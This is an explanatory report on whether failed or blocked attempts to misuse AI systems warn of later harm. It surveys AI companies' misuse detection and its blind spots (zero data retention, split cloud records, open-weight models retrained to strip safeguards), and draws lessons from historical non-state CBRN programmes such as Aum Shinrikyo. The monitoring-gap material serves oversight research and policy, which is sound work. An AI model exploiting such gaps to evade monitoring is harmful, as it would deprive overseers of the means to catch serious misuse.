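# Failed and abandoned misuse attempts as warning signs of AI-enabled harm

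## What counts as a failed misuse attempt and what it could warn of

A misuse attempt is an effort to use an AI system for serious harm, whether or not the system helps. People have tried to use chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems for fraud, computer intrusion and violence. Companies that run these systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), respond by refusing requests and closing accounts. Many attempts fail because the company stops them, the person lacks the skill, or the person loses interest.

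Aviation and the chemical industry have long collected reports of events that nearly went wrong, on the theory that the same weaknesses will eventually cause an accident. This reasoning less clearly applies to people who try to do harm and fail, because a person who meets a refusal, unlike a faulty part, may either give up or try again elsewhere with more care. AI companies hold a large record of failed attempts and have to decide which cases to keep on file, which to investigate, and which to pass on to the police or a regulator.

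### Four ways to fail

In a blocked attempt, the AI company stops the actor through a refusal, an automatic filter or an account ban. For example, a man asks a chatbot to help him poison his colleagues, the chatbot declines, and the company closes his account.

In a botched attempt, the actor goes ahead but fails because of their own errors or lack of means. For example, an extremist gets some help from a chatbot in making a bomb, but the bomb does not go off. In an abandoned attempt, the actor gives up without anyone stopping them. For example, a student spends two weeks asking how to shut down a power company's network, then starts a new job and never returns to the idea. In a foiled plot, the police or another authority stops the actor. For example, two brothers use a chatbot to choose a target, but their sister calls the police, who arrest them before they act.

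These categories can overlap in practice. If a user gets one refusal and never comes back, the attempt might count as blocked or abandoned, depending on whether the refusal stopped him or he was never serious. Someone banned by one company may continue with another account, model or method (known as displacement) and then fail, which could count as one attempt or two. Anyone who keeps records needs a rule for what counts as one attempt, because ten refusals in an evening can come from ten people or from one.

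All four cases count the same in harm statistics, since nobody got hurt. They differ in what prevented the harm and how long that obstacle is likely to last. The poisoner may lack only a willing assistant, which another model could supply. The bomb-maker lacks skill, but could make up for it with practice or uplift (how much more an actor can do with an AI system than without it). The student may well have the means but no longer wants to go through with it. The brothers are in custody and unlikely to succeed themselves, but their plan may have been sound and somebody else could copy it. The cause of a failure is therefore a better guide to what comes next than the fact that the attempt failed, because some causes go away much more easily than others.

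### Near misses, incidents and hazards

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Writers on AI disagree about whether to call such an event an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident that covers both harm events and near misses, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

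The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, uses the word more narrowly. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. They list four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health
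- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is defined the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards and intentional misuse as a form of use. So a failed misuse attempt is an AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. It is a serious AI hazard if that harm could plausibly have included deaths or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

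Much depends on how the company applies the word "plausibly", and it may have only the user's words to go on. The same question about a poison is close to harmless from a bored teenager but alarming from someone with a grudge and a laboratory.

The OECD scheme also sorts events by their harm and leaves out why the harm failed to occur. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reduced 88 candidate criteria to 29 for a standard report. The eight headings they had used to group the candidates included harm details, the AI model and the economic context, but there was none for the person behind the event. Those headings suit a report on a biased hiring tool better than one on a would-be attacker. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, draw on earlier work to argue that security reports need more information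 about the attacker, while safety reports usually start from a harm that a model's failure caused. Misuse has features of both, since outsiders bear the danger, as in safety, and a malicious person causes it, as in security.

Computer security has dealt with malicious people for longer. The European Union's NIS2 directive on network security has a legal definition of a near miss, which covers threats to data or services that somebody stopped in time or that came to nothing. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) divides these events further by whether a human or a system made the difference, and whether it did so by acting or by failing to act. The last column of the table extends this scheme to AI misuse.

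| Category | What averts the harm | Example in cybersecurity | Possible counterpart in AI misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, active | A person notices the attack and intervenes | A bank employee queries a misspelled word in a fraudulent payment order | A reviewer reads a flagged conversation and bans the user |
| Human, passive | A person does not take the step that the attack needs | An employee believes a fraudulent email but forgets to answer it | The target of an AI-written scam never gets round to replying |
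| System, active | Software detects the threat and responds | Antivirus software isolates a virus | A filter cuts off a dangerous answer |
| System, passive | The state of the system happens to defeat the attack | Malware does not suit the victim's software | An AI-written attack program fails on the target's machines |

The misspelled payment order was part of the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, in which the attackers tried to take nearly one billion US dollars. The employee's question saved roughly 850 to 870 million. Some of the money was already gone, so the event was both a near miss and a real loss.

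Van Steen and colleagues are most wary of the passive system cases. An organisation that survives because the attacker's malware was incompatible with its systems has no evidence that its defences work, but may conclude that they are strong. The researchers recommend starting with the active cases, which are easier to monitor and reinforce, but they would keep the passive ones, since a record of interventions alone would give a skewed picture of why attacks fail.

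Under their scheme, an automatic block counts as a near miss only if the system was the final or nearly final barrier. A chatbot's refusal to a person with no materials, no skill and several more obstacles ahead would not qualify, so an AI company's count of refusals is not a count of near misses. The scheme also describes events from the defender's side, so a botched attempt fits awkwardly under "system, passive", and an abandoned one hardly fits at all because the attacker changed their mind.

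### Three different predictions

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before an outcome does, and so helps to predict it. Building permits are a leading indicator of construction because builders need them first, and decades of figures show how closely the two move together. A near miss is a single event, so near misses can become an indicator only if someone counts them consistently and shows that the count changes before the harm does. Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that there is little to check the count against.

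People who call failed attempts "warning signs" may be predicting any of three things: that the same actor will succeed later, that other people will succeed with the same method, or that the overall threat is rising. Each prediction needs its own evidence, and one can be true when the others are false.

To show that failure predicts later success by the same actor, a researcher would have to follow people and groups for years after a failed attempt, including those who never tried again, and compare them with similar people who never made an attempt. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed repeatedly before its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, and the person who committed the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in Canada had been banned by OpenAI months earlier. Both cases are well known because people were killed, so they cannot be used to estimate how many failed attempts are never followed by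 a successful one.

AI companies are badly placed to find out whether a misuse attempt failed. Banning an account protects the service, but it also cuts off the company's best source of information about what the user does next. In March 2025, Anthropic described banning a skilled user who was building tools to break into security cameras, and said it did not know whether the user had succeeded.

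Evidence from criminal markets suggests that some people do carry on. Police dismantled Archetyp Market, an online drug market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. According to Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026), a new market called BlackOps opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November. Europol takes this growth as support for the view that closures push users to new sites. But drug dealers have a steady income to protect and other markets they can readily move to, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how a lone attacker behaves after a refusal.

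Predicting what other people will do requires much less knowledge of the actor, and one well-documented attempt can provide much of the evidence. The useful facts are how far the attempt got, which barrier stopped it, and whether that barrier exists everywhere else. Testers can repeat the attempt under controlled conditions, on current models and again on new ones. Investigators can look for unrelated accounts that try the same thing. If a clumsy actor came close, a competent one might succeed, so a failure can be worrying even when it suggests that the person who failed is not much of a threat. If the method itself does not work, imitators will fail too.

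A single case is almost no evidence that the threat is rising. Showing a rise requires a rate over time, with a fixed definition of an attempt, a known number of users and filters of constant sensitivity. Published totals fall well short of this. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but accounts can be banned for any breach of the company's terms, including the rules on which countries it serves. Users lodged 52,000 appeals in the same period, and the company overturned 1,700 bans. Such totals can rise because more people want to do harm, because more people use Claude, or because the filters improved. They can also fall without the threat falling, if would-be attackers move to models that nobody monitors.

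### How a company comes to see an attempt

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal doesn't alert anyone, so a separate system has to flag the conversation. The main tool for this is the classifier, an automatic filter that labels requests or answers as allowed or dangerous. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running alongside a conversation, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. When one detects something, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether.

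OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained human reviewers then read a flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, the company bans the user, closes their other accounts and tries to detect new ones. A small number of cases are investigated further, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI lists people who repeatedly try to misuse its services among the hard cases it is working on.

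Some attempts look innocent when each message is read separately. Anthropic therefore uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together, which can reveal a troubling pattern across an account's requests. Anthropic also gets leads from outside the company, and its *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside its own detection tools.

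Companies are more likely to learn of blocked attempts than of botched or abandoned ones. A company learns of a foiled plot when the police ask for records or a newspaper reports the arrest. It will rarely learn that an attempt was botched, since the failure happens in a garage or on somebody else's network. An abandoned attempt appears as an account that went quiet, but accounts also go quiet when their owners switch to a rival model or have got everything they needed. Public databases do not supply the missing cases. The monitor behind the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) relies on news coverage, so it will not normally include an attempt that a company stops in private.

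### Where the company cannot look

Detecting a pattern requires stored conversations, and some services store none. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default when developers build on its models. Approved business customers can have their content excluded from those logs. Under the strictest version, zero data retention, existing safety systems check each interaction on its own and staff cannot review the content, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). This makes it very hard to spot a person who spreads an attempt over many innocuous requests.

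Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how they handle business customers' data in 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) made 30-day retention mandatory for the company's most capable models from June, even for business customers whose data had previously not been retained. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that difficult. In September the company announced a compromise, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The data sits in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's own staff receive the flags. OpenAI previewed a similar design in August, under which it receives only the category and severity of an alert.

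These arrangements make patterns visible again, but the full details of a failed attempt end up with the customer. That may matter little when the customer is a large bank with its own security team, but it matters more if an outsider has stolen the bank's credentials. Anthropic reports that some of its customers have already had their credentials stolen. OpenAI does reserve the right to keep and review flagged content from particular customers when it needs to investigate severe risks, after telling them in writing.

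Sales through cloud providers split the record further. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* documentation states that Amazon does not give the model's developer the prompts and answers it retains. If someone uses Claude through Amazon one week and directly from Anthropic the next, each company has only part of the record. Short retention also makes slow plots harder to detect. If nothing trips a filter within 30 days, the records of the early steps are usually gone by the time the later ones look suspicious.

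The largest gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a private computer. The developer can't see the conversations and has no account to close, although ordinary security software may still catch the resulting attack, according to SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor*. Users can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a request that only a monitored service could usefully answer this year may be answerable on a private computer next year, so a company's record of blocking it will not be reassuring for long.

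It is uncertain how many attackers have already moved to self-hosted models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that criminals' use of these models was growing but still limited in practice, because the models performed worse than commercial ones. That finding rests largely on underground forum discussions among cybercriminals in early 2026, so it doesn't show what people who never post on such forums were doing.

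## What followed failure in non-state weapons programmes

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent five years trying to make and use biological and chemical weapons. Most of its attacks failed, and some went unnoticed outside the group. It then killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as the most extensive non-state one uncovered so far. Writers on terrorism therefore return to Aum when they argue about whether failures are a warning.

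Much of what is known about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes comes from former members, some of whom were on death row when they talked. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing them around 2008. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) warn in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study first published in 2011, that these informants had their own points of view and gaps in their memories. The head of the biological programme refused to speak to the researchers. Many of the dates and quantities therefore rest on one or two people's recollections.

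### The attacks nobody noticed

Shoko Asahara opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984, and by the end of 1989 his organisation, Aum Shinrikyo, had about 4,000 followers. Its leaders turned to violence gradually. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during religious training, and they burned his body to keep the death from hurting Aum's application for legal recognition as a religion. A few months later they strangled a friend of his who wanted to leave. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

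The police already had reasons to investigate Aum. The killers had left an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat, parents had been complaining that the cult took their children and their property, and a national magazine had just run a series about it. Investigators visited the cult 16 days after the murders, when Asahara was in Germany, but made no progress. Aum had also gained religious status that August, which brought tax advantages and some legal protection from the state.

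In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. He received 1,783 of about half a million votes and decided that ordinary people were not worth saving. He then told his lieutenants to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. According to Danzig and colleagues, the cult sprayed its product in and around Tokyo 20 to 40 times between March and July. The targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace.

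Nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. These were botched attempts, as defined earlier, and they left no victims, complaints or crime scene. An outsider in the summer of 1990 could have known that Aum was probably violent, but had almost no way of knowing that it was trying to make weapons.

### A fraud case interrupts the work

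A land dispute stopped the programme in 1990. In May the Aum cult used a front company to buy a site in the village of Namino, and began building without permits. Residents found out who the owner was and protested, and in October the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud. The police did not know that the cult was setting up a chemical weapons plant there.

The remaining leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming. They dismantled the facility and removed every trace of their chemical and biological work. The arrested men spent about 50 days in custody, and the court cases and the feud with the village took up a lot of the leadership's time. The weapons work suffered because the leaders did most of it themselves.

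Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure on Aum was weak, but that even occasional or merely expected investigations held its programmes back considerably. The Namino arrests are their best example. The arrests did not change what Asahara wanted, though, and the feud strengthened the cult's belief that it was being persecuted. The biological attacks had also already failed by October, so some of the pause might have happened without the arrests.

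The biological programme started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. No outside event seems to explain the timing. Tomomasa Nakagawa, who was Asahara's doctor and took part in the weapons work, told the researchers that everything depended on Asahara's mood. An observer who knew all the facts in 1991 could reasonably have concluded that the programme had been abandoned, so a long silence is not a reliable sign of safety.

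### The smell in Kameido

Outsiders came closest to discovering the biological programme in the summer of 1993, in Kameido, a district of eastern Tokyo where Aum had an eight-storey building. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs the events day by day. On 29 June five residents reported a foul smell to the local environmental health office. The next day the office registered 41 complaints, some about nausea and vomiting, and its officials asked to inspect the building, but Aum refused. On 1 July neighbours saw mist coming from the roof and made 118 complaints.

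Officials took air samples, photographed the roof and collected some of the dark fluid that had settled on the side of the building. They put the fluid in a refrigerator. On 2 July Asahara gave in to the residents and agreed to stop using the rooftop equipment and leave. When officials finally got inside on 16 July, the equipment was gone.

Accounts differ about who took the samples. Bleek writes that the police gathered them and that nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. Takahashi and colleagues say the environmental officials took them. Their account is more detailed, and their team included the scientists who analysed the fluid. The local authorities released the one remaining sample for testing only in November 1999, after long negotiations. It contained a strain of anthrax bacteria that vets use to vaccinate animals and that is generally harmless to healthy people. The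 researchers also telephoned doctors at 39 medical facilities serving the area, and none recalled a case of anthrax.

A prompt test would have shown that Aum, which the authorities already suspected of abducting former members and critics, was spraying anthrax bacteria over a residential district. Although the strain was harmless, the result would still have been a reason to worry about the cult's intentions. But the officials were dealing with a complaint about a smell, and nobody suspected biological weapons. Takashi Kakimi, who became head of criminal affairs at the National Police Agency that September, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not then recognise Aum as a dangerous organisation.

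The cult continued the programme after the complaints but moved the work to its rural base near Mount Fuji, a clear case of displacement. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it carried out another 10 to 20 releases in Tokyo during July and August, which also failed.

### The change to chemical weapons

By August 1993, according to Nakagawa, Asahara was paying more attention to chemical weapons and less to the biological programme. The cult had a capable chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, who had made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin that summer. The leadership ordered a factory built to produce it in bulk. The United Nations estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million. About 100 followers eventually worked there, but the factory never produced sarin, and the sarin the cult did make came from Tsuchiya's laboratory.

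The first sarin attacks failed too. In November 1993 the cult tried to kill Daisaku Ikeda, leader of a rival religious movement, and had no effect. It tried again in December. An engineer warned Hideo Murai, the senior leader in charge, that the attack vehicle would catch fire, but Murai overruled him. The vehicle did catch fire, and one of the attackers was so badly poisoned that he needed emergency treatment to survive.

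This looked like a fiasco from outside, but it convinced many members of the cult that sarin worked. The cult built a much better vehicle, and in May 1994 it tried to kill another lawyer but failed. On 27 June it released sarin in Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were about to rule on a case against it. The wind carried the gas into nearby homes. The judges survived, but eight other people died in what was Aum's first mass killing. Danzig and colleagues count 200 injured, while the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 140.

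### What the police knew before Tokyo

After the Matsumoto attack, the local police suspected one of the victims because he had weedkiller at home. But within a month the prefectural police had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. In July people living near Aum's Mount Fuji base complained of a strange smell. The National Police Agency ordered soil samples from the area on 7 October, and its laboratory found sarin residue in them on 16 November, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article about Kakimi's recollections.

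Four months passed before the subway attack. *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute, describes a search plan that the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau drew up nine days after the laboratory result. The plan called for 600 investigators and a first search within two to three months, and senior officials met to discuss it on 15 December. The police worried that raiding a sarin plant would endanger their officers. Japan also had no law against making poison gas, so they needed to tie Aum to a particular killing, assault or kidnapping. That December, the cult used another nerve agent to murder a man it suspected of informing on it.

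On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the sarin residue on its front page. Aum's leaders again expected a raid, and their followers spent the next two months destroying or hiding chemicals, equipment and papers, though they missed some. In March a fingerprint linked a member to a kidnapping, and the police planned a raid for the 22nd. The cult found out, hurriedly made a batch of sarin from material that Nakagawa had hidden, and attacked trains near police headquarters on the 20th. Japan's Ministry of Justice states that Asahara ordered the attack to prevent the raid. The attack killed 13 people, and more than 5,800 others later received compensation as victims. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports a 14th death, in 2020, from the after-effects.

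A lawyer for the survivors told ABC News that the attack could have been prevented. This is hard to dispute for the last four months before the attack, when the police had chemical evidence of sarin at the base of a group linked to an earlier mass poisoning. Their delay is a lesson about acting on strong evidence rather than judging a failed attempt. The smell in Kameido is a better test of whether anyone can recognise a near miss. Danzig and colleagues caution that Aum's abilities were difficult to assess even in retrospect and would have been far harder to judge at the time.

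Outside pressure on Aum Shinrikyo had a different effect each time. In response to it, the cult shut its programmes down in 1990, moved them in 1993, and got rid of most of its chemical stock in January 1995. In March 1995 the pressure triggered its worst attack. In 1990 and 1993 those applying the pressure did not know what they were interrupting. By 1995 the police and the press knew about the sarin, but Aum learned of the planned police raid while its leaders were still free to act.

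### Persistence against difficulty

Bleek argues from Aum's history that failed attacks may be a warning of more successful ones. Aum kept going after repeated failures, tried to correct its mistakes, and grew bolder because its early crimes had no consequences. Bleek also borrows a policy argument from the "broken windows" theory of policing, that a firm response to small offences makes larger ones less likely. Danzig and colleagues similarly find no comfort in a determined group's failures, since persistence can eventually succeed. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, because they pursue strange and useless ideas until they find one that works.

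Others concluded from the same failures that the task was difficult. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that biological weapons capable of mass killing must be harder to make than many officials claimed, because Aum could not produce one despite having money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Rosenau also blames the cult itself, whose paranoia and tendency to fantasise hindered sound scientific judgement.

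In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) finds little in the record of terrorist groups to support the claim that a biological attack was a matter of when, not whether. US officials and commentators had repeated that claim for a decade. The two most serious efforts, by Aum and al-Qaeda, had failed at an early stage. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were the exception, but the FBI later attributed them to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, which makes them poor evidence of what an ordinary terrorist group can do.

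Both readings can be right because they answer different questions. Rosenau and Leitenberg ask whether the method works, and the facts support their reading. Aum's biological attacks failed in 1990, in 1993 and again on 15 March 1995, five days before the subway attack, and none of those failures led to a biological success. Bleek mostly asks whether the group would keep trying to kill people, and it did. A forecaster in 1993 who knew everything about the biological programme but nothing about Tsuchiya's chemical work would have correctly predicted that anthrax would fail, but would have missed the danger Aum still posed.

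The chemical programme fits Bleek's argument more closely. The cult went from its first failed attack to a mass killing in about seven months, improving its methods on the way. One reason for the contrast, according to Danzig and colleagues, is that Aum had a fair idea of how well its chemical weapons worked but never found out what was wrong with its biological ones. A group can learn from a failure only if it can tell why it happened. The chemical success also counts against Rosenau's organisational explanation as a full account, because the same paranoid cult, with the same leader, produced sarin.

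The "broken windows" part of Bleek's argument has weaker support. The Namino arrests were a firm response to a modest offence, and they delayed Aum's programme by perhaps a year or more. Aum then resumed its work and committed more serious offences. Perhaps sustained pressure would have ended the programme, but nobody tried it before March 1995.

Aum's intention to kill changed much less than its choice of means. If an AI company records a blocked attempt only under the weapon the user asked about, it may therefore miss the same user coming back to ask about something easier.

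### Programmes that ended

Aum is a single case, and Bleek calls it idiosyncratic. A few other programmes help show how much of Aum's history is peculiar to it, but estimating how often failed groups later succeed requires counts across many groups.

In 1984 members of the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated food in restaurants in the town of The Dalles. This was a trial run for a plan to keep voters at home during a county election, and it made 751 people ill but killed no one. Health investigators at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and the truth came out about a year later, when the commune was falling apart. The method had worked and the authorities had missed it, which on Bleek's account should have encouraged the group to go further, but it did not repeat the poisoning on election day. No single defeat could make Asahara's aim of bringing about the end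 of the world pointless, whereas the commune's leaders had a limited political aim and little reason to continue once they could no longer win the election.

Al-Qaeda's biological programme is the best-documented case of one that failed and led to nothing. Leitenberg dates it from 1997 or 1998 to December 2001. The group first invested no more than about $4,000. After several months Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, judged the early work a waste of effort and money, but concluded that the quickest and cheapest way forward was to find a specialist.

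The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate, who gathered literature and tried to buy supplies in Europe but was unwilling to do the laboratory work. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences, did it instead, spending several months at a site near Kandahar in Afghanistan. He apparently never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. After the American invasion in late 2001, troops overran the site and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat. An Indonesian associate later told interrogators that they had planned to move the work to Indonesia.

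By 2005, Leitenberg had found no public sign that al-Qaeda had resumed its weapons programme. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the programme as poorly carried out and without results.

 

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme ended more because of the invasion of Afghanistan than because of its failures. Much like Asahara, al-Zawahiri had responded to the first disappointment by changing his approach, and nobody knows what Sufaat would have achieved with another two years. A US presidential commission reported in March 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than analysts believed before the war. Leitenberg was sceptical because the commission itself doubted the reliability of some of its information.

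Other groups have also failed to make chemical weapons. Leitenberg reports that insurgents in Iraq tried twice to produce basic chemical agents around the time of the 2003 invasion, and failed both times despite help from several chemists. Islamic State, a jihadist group that held territory in Iraq and Syria, did later make and use such weapons. Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, compared it with Aum and concluded that a chemical effort becomes more likely when a group has a safe haven or can change its technical approach. That fits Aum's history well, but both groups succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether groups that failed lacked these advantages.

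Later accounts also exaggerate some failed plots. In 2003 British officials announced that they had found traces of the poison ricin in a London flat. Government scientists had already established that there was none, but a colleague passed on the wrong result. Two years later a United Nations group was still telling the Security Council that the plotters had come close to an attack. Leitenberg also thinks public alarm can encourage terrorists to seek biological weapons. Al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999 that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. After his own failures, Asahara suspected that the American warnings were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

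### If hands-on knowledge matters less

One common explanation for Aum's biological failures is a lack of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down. Bleek compares it to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Danzig and colleagues use it to explain why Aum's chemist got further than its biologist. In their account, a trained chemist could learn much of what he needed from published literature, while the biological work required experience the cult lacked. If this explanation is right, the old failures are fairly reassuring, because reading more would not have helped.

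In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge has been overrated as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and to past efforts to write down laboratory procedures in full. From these they identify elements of technical success that a language model can describe. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task relevant to making dangerous viruses, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. In their view, safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

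Their evidence has limits. A conversation can show that a model's instructions are accurate, but not that a beginner could follow them in a lab. The Norwegian example concerns chemistry, where Danzig and colleagues already thought written sources could help a person a great deal. It is weaker support for the claim about biology, where the two sides disagree.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, Aum's biological record is a poor guide to what a similar group could do today, though such a group would still face some of Aum's other problems. Bleek thinks several obstacles stood between Aum and a successful biological attack, any one of which might have been enough to stop it. Advice does not supply materials, and people can ignore it, as Murai ignored his own engineer's accurate warning about the fire. But Aum's lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and a group that could check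 its work against a competent outside source might have found its mistakes sooner.

AI advice could also help groups get expertise without exposing their plans, which both Aum and al-Qaeda struggled to do. Aum kept its weapons work within a small inner circle, which protected the secret but cut it off from people with the right skills. Al-Qaeda looked for specialists, but anyone a group tries to recruit can refuse, talk or get arrested. A group that can ask an AI model has less need to recruit, so the police lose one of their chances to hear about the plan. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may gain that chance instead, but nobody does if it runs on the group's own computer.

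## What the records of failed and foiled plots show

To judge how often a failed weapons programme leads to something worse, researchers need a list of plots that includes obscure ones as well as those of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps such a list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events by violent non-state actors in 65 countries between 1990 and 2024. About three-quarters involved a chemical agent, and fewer than a quarter involved a biological one.

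*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced an earlier version of the database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), with 517 events up to 2017. Binder and Ackerman built it because most research on the subject relied on theory or on a few famous cases. According to START, earlier lists mostly gave every source equal weight, and their compilers made little effort to check that an event had happened. Such checks matter because some reports are false, as with the ricin reported in the London flat.

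START's researchers use only public material and do not interview investigators or see restricted government files. This is common in research on old plots. Ackerman and Pinson (2022), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, point out that news articles, government reports and court documents are often all that remains after a decade, and propose a way to score how reliable they are. For each event, START's staff record up to 106 variables, including the agent, the target and how far the plot got.

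The main database excludes purely criminal cases. It therefore omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012, although a poisoner with a private grudge may need the same materials and skills as a terrorist. START has begun a separate database for criminal cases, with 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, in which at least 64 people died.

### Reaching an attack and doing harm

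Binder counted 308 failed or abandoned plots and 283 "successful attacks" in a talk in October 2024, according to START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*. His report three months later lists 284 "attacks or attempted attacks" among the 593 events, which leaves 309 others. START does not explain the extra event in each group. The most likely reason is new entries, since the web page for START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* dates the last update to 31 December 2024, between the talk and the report.

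The change in wording matters more than the change in number. The two totals are so close that they must cover nearly the same events, which means the 283 "successful" attacks included attempts that hurt nobody. The database therefore counts many botched attempts as attacks, and the 308 "failed" plots mostly ended before anyone tried to use a weapon.

Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone with a CBRN agent, and another 28 have an unknown death toll. Binder gives the 65 as 31.3% of the attacks, but 65 of 284 is 22.9%. At least 159 attacks caused injuries. Known deaths over the 35 years total 546.

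The share of plots that reached an attack differs widely by ideology. It was 61% for cults (27 of 44), 35% for Islamists (70 of 199) and 9% for the right wing (2 of 22). Binder's table labels this share "success", but it is not a reliable ranking of competence because it also depends on how many of the plots that never reached an attack became public. All 22 anti-abortion events in the database are attacks, though it is hard to believe that no opponent of abortion ever planned one and dropped the idea. Where the ideology is unknown, 45 of 60 events are attacks, probably because unidentified perpetrators rarely enter the record unless they attack.

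The figure for cults also depends on how releases are counted. Danzig and colleagues estimated that Aum alone carried out 30 to 60 biological releases in 1990 and 1993, more than the 27 attacks that START records for all cults. START must have either grouped many of those releases into single events or left them out. Counting each one separately would push the cults' share well above 61%, even though none of the releases made anyone ill.

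### What failures reveal and how many there are

Binder suggests that abandoned and otherwise failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do, since they show which agents people chose, how they tried to get them and where they got stuck. But he also finds that the yearly number of attacks does not closely track the yearly number of "non-attacks", his term for plots that the actors abandoned or the authorities stopped before an attack.

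Attacks came in bursts, each by one group: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Non-attacks varied less, rising fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, then falling sharply before rising again in 2008–2012 and 2015–2020.

These findings are compatible, because one is about the content of failed plots and the other is about their number. But they have very different consequences for the three predictions people make from failures. The yearly counts weaken the claim that more failures mean a rising threat. Anyone tracking non-attacks would have been reassured by the drop after 2005, shortly before the burst of attacks in Iraq. With Islamic State, the two counts rose and fell in a similar pattern, but the non-attacks came one to two years after the attacks, too late to be a leading indicator.

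Binder also thinks that the surges and declines in non-attacks match periods of stronger enforcement. If so, the count partly measures police effort. A worldwide total may also hide a warning within one group, since the causes of the bursts differed by place. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, and a foiled plot in London has little bearing on those. Counts for a single group might be more useful, but most groups have too few events to show a trend.

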